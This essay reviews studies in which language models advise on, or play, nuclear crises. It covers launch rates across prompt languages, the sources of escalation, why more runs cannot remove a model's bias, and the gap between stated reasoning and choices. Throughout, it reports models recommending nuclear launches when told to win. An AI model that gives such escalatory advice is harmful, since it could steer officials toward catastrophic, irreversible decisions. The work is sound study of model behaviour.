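*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested how the language of the prompt affects models' advice. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last round of a ten-round contest, with the first nine rounds already fixed. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game immediately, with no retaliation possible. The prompt also tells the model that Alpha's leaders expect it to win. Each model answered 30 times in each of four languages, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead.

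| Model and Alpha's position | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, far ahead | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, far ahead | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-5.2, far ahead | 100% | 97% |

Touchent then varied the language of the prompt and the language in which Claude Sonnet was told to reason separately. With an English prompt and Alpha far ahead, Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and in 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. When only the prompt was changed to Japanese, it launched in 80 percent of runs, a drop that could be due to chance.

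Anyone who runs such studies risks having a minor change in the prompt greatly alter the results. Adding an instruction to reason in English, the language Claude was already using, raised its launch rate in this situation from 40 percent to 93 percent.

Five of the nine models showed no language effect, mostly because they launched almost every time in every language. English did not always produce the most launches. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 percent of English runs but in all French and Portuguese runs.

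Alpha's opponent is not a nuclear peer, so the study tests restraint when Alpha faces no threat of retaliation. The scenario is closer to the bombing of Japan in 1945 than to a disarming strike against an enemy's nuclear forces. Several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use, so Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. A model that launches in the game might still refuse to recommend a real attack.

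### Where does the escalation come from?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, played by AI models. They expected the models to escalate. The models set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

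League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If "a few" means three, the two peaceful versions add up to six games without nuclear use, which is compatible with a true rate of nuclear use as high as 39 percent. They accept that they can't tell which difference from Payne's study mattered. But their result raises the possibility that researchers have been measuring the effects of their own game designs rather than the models.

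There are three main explanations for the escalation, and each has some evidence behind it.

One explanation is that the behavior comes from the models themselves, including how developers trained them. Different models do act differently in the same situation. In one of Payne's scenarios, Claude and Gemini reached a nuclear threat against cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear signal. Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training on human feedback, in which developers reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly. On this view, the training creates a high threshold for escalation, which a deadline can overcome. Panda and Reddie describe the hypothesis the other way round, as an explanation of why models escalate. The results for GPT-4-Base fit Payne's version better, because that model lacked this training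 and used nuclear weapons far more often than GPT-4. But it was also worse at following instructions, so some of its attacks may have been closer to random choices.

Panda and Reddie put more weight on the models' training texts. Classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about de-escalating a war or accepting defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their doubts stay in private meetings. Touchent's results give this explanation some support. Japanese has many words for people and objects that survived the atomic bombings, and Claude used moral language more often when it reasoned in Japanese. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and nobody outside the AI companies can inspect the training texts.

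League and Dawson suspect that the game itself, especially the goals it sets, leads models to escalate. Payne's rules are stronger evidence for this than League and Dawson's own few runs. His program gave territory to whichever side escalated further, so conceding could lose the game. Threats against cities also counted for less until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. Ten of the 30 options were nuclear, so a player choosing at random would pick a nuclear option a third of the time. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues also suggests that goals matter. When they added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese boats more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

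GPT-5.2 took part in three of the studies, so its results are a useful comparison.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | Long game against an armed opponent | Limited use or higher in 1 of 6 plays |
| Payne, with deadline | Shorter game with higher stakes | Limited use or higher in 8 of 8 plays |
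| Touchent | One move, told to win, no retaliation possible | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

The rows count different things, but that alone can't explain a range from under 2 percent to 100 percent. The model and its training texts were the same throughout, so most of the difference must come from the situation. This is the best evidence so far for League and Dawson's explanation, though it doesn't show whether the goal, the menu, the deadline or the lack of retaliation mattered most.

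League and Dawson propose an experiment to find out. Researchers would use one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and vary whether players choose their own goals or are assigned them, and whether they describe their moves freely or pick from a menu. Playing 100 games of each of the four combinations would allow a comparison of 200 games with assigned goals and 200 with goals the players chose. The same games could be regrouped to compare menus with free moves. Groups of 200 are large enough to detect a rise in nuclear use from 10 to 20 percent, and running all 400 games would take very little computing.

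The experiment wouldn't test the effect of the training texts, because a single model has only one set of them. To test that, developers could train two copies of a model, one of them on much more writing about de-escalation, and have both play the same game.

Even clear evidence that the game's setup explains the models' choices would not be very reassuring. Real governments have goals in a crisis, and an official who asks a model for advice will probably state those goals. If models recommend nuclear weapons mainly when someone tells them to win, the danger is greatest when leaders are most likely to consult them.

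### Why more games don't remove bias

A model can play thousands of games, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. But repetition removes only random error. If researchers use a model to estimate how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons, the expected size of the squared error is

mean squared error = bias² + variance / n,

where n is the number of games. The bias is the gap between the model's long-run rate and the leaders' true rate, and the variance measures how much single games differ from one another.

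Suppose leaders would use nuclear weapons in 5 percent of crises like the one in the game, and the model uses them in 25 percent of games. The bias is 0.20, and the variance of a single game's outcome is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19.

| Games | Bias² | Variance / n | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.019 | 24 points |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0019 | 20.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.00002 | 20 points |

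After the first hundred games, more runs with the model barely reduce the error. League and Dawson liken the problem to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb is on the scale, an error that repeated weighing doesn't correct. Human players have biases too, but suppose theirs is only 5 points, so that they use nuclear weapons in 10 percent of games. Fifteen games with people, as many as CSIS and MIT ran on Taiwan, would then have a typical error of about 9 points and be more accurate than 10,000 games with the model. These bias figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, because there are no real cases to compare with.

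Using several models helps only if their biases differ. Averaging the results from ERNIE and GLM, for example, would cancel some of their differences, but not a tendency that both had learned from the same books.

Bias matters less to researchers who want to measure a change, but it cancels out only if it is the same in both conditions, and often it isn't. GPT-5.2 launched in 100 percent of Touchent's English runs, so its launch rate could not rise, and a study of what makes leaders more aggressive would have found no effect.

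The formula looks quite different when researchers are studying the model itself. A company or defense ministry that wants to know how often a particular system recommends nuclear use does not need the system to match a human rate, and a thousand runs will measure its behavior in the test setting very well. But the test may not resemble the way officials would use the system.

League and Dawson suggest checking language models by comparing their play with mathematically optimal strategies in games that have them, with decisions in past crises, and with human players. None of these checks covers the decision to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed peer.

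### Recited history, stated reasons and new versions

Models are hard to check against past crises because their training data includes how those crises ended. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A model that recognizes the Cuban Missile Crisis might likewise choose restraint because the real crisis ended that way, and researchers could mistake this for good judgment.

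Payne's two states resemble the Cold War superpowers, so the models may have been copying what they had read about that period. One state has a young, Harvard-educated president who worries about looking weak, and the other has an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. Payne replies that a model copying the Cold War would have avoided nuclear use, and that three models given the same briefing behaved in three different ways. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the models were replaying events, but a weaker one to the claim that they were repeating Cold War writing about strategy, much of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable.

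League and Dawson propose finding out where a model stops reciting history by starting with a historical crisis exactly as it happened, then changing more and more details until the model departs from the record.

The reasons models give for their moves are also uncertain evidence of why they made them. Payne's players produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times the length of the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. The models wrote their assessments before choosing, so the choice could not have shaped the text directly, but the text did not necessarily cause the choice. In games without a deadline, for example, GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its restraint was losing the game and then chose restraint again.

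Touchent found that in English runs with Alpha far ahead, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral language and 11 of the 17 where it did not. This doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint, since the model produced both together. The experiment that changed the reasoning language is better evidence because the researcher controlled which language the model used. Researchers could go further by editing a model's written reasons before it chooses and seeing whether the choice changes.

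Companies release new versions of their models faster than researchers can study the old ones. Payne's February 2026 paper used Claude Sonnet 4, and by August Touchent was testing Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company can also update a model in the middle of a study. Researchers can prevent this by storing a copy locally, which also makes classified scenarios easier to run, but the most advanced models, which may be the ones officials use, are usually available only through their developers. League and Dawson want to test whether findings carry over from one model to another. If findings don't carry over, each one will be useful only while people still use the version tested.

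### Do these games tell us anything about nuclear war?

Panda and Reddie think that many people who read about these studies make a "category error". In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, and games between models provide data only about models. They expect any nuclear war in the near future to involve human decisions. They still think Payne's results could help AI companies change how their models behave. They also suggest that strategists write more about tolerating defeat, partly because future models will be trained on it.

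League and Dawson agree that we can learn little from such games about how people would fight, but they reply that the decision-maker is changing. If a president decides with the help of an AI system, the system is part of the decision, and a game that includes only the president is incomplete. They would define wargaming as the study of decision-makers, human or not.

I think the two sides disagree less than their definitions suggest. Panda and Reddie are right to object to using models as stand-ins for people, and the formula for bias shows why scale can't solve the problem. League and Dawson are right that an AI adviser's tendencies deserve study before anyone relies on it. But a game between two models doesn't show how a person would respond to the advice. A president might ignore a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, or might consider an option more readily after seeing it on a screen.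 Neither Payne's games nor the two sets of single questions included a human who could accept or reject what the model proposed. Measuring how the advice affects human decisions requires experimental wargames with human players, with and without an AI adviser.

A more optimistic view is that simulations can help people explore possibilities without predicting anything. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article by Leo Keay for the British defense think tank RUSI, describes hundreds of simulated runs of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider conflict in 2035. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side faced conventional defeat rather than the collapse of its state, and it usually stayed limited. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players.

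The agreement with human games is encouraging. In the CSIS and MIT games, Chinese teams also turned to nuclear weapons when their invasion was failing. But Keay gave the model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, so its output may partly reflect what he put in. The claim that nuclear use usually stays limited is also about frequency, the kind of result that bias affects most. Simulations are safer as a source of ideas. If one run in five hundred shows a route to war that planners hadn't considered, they can assess it regardless of how often it occurred.

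### Using AI in games with human players

Panda and Reddie see more promise in using models to help people run wargames. Before a game, a model can draft the scenario and the events that umpires introduce to put pressure on players. It can also prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and look for contradictions in the scenario that would make players stop taking it seriously. Designers now do most of this by hand. Between rounds, umpires have to read every team's orders and write the next stage in a hurry.

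During play, a model can help a team think through how its opponent might respond, or help umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible. Afterwards, it can search hundreds of pages of notes for patterns across teams and for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. Human analysts would still interpret the findings.

These uses make repeated games cheaper, and the data still come from human decisions. But a model that helps umpires could bias the results even if it plays for neither side. Rivera and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the consequences of every turn, whichever model was playing. If its descriptions made each crisis sound worse than the moves justified, they could have encouraged escalation in every game. Designers can check for this by having human umpires rule on a sample of the same moves and comparing the two sets of rulings.

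Mistakes in debrief analysis are easier to catch because a researcher can reread the transcript, but an error in a scenario or a ruling is harder to undo because the players have already reacted to it.
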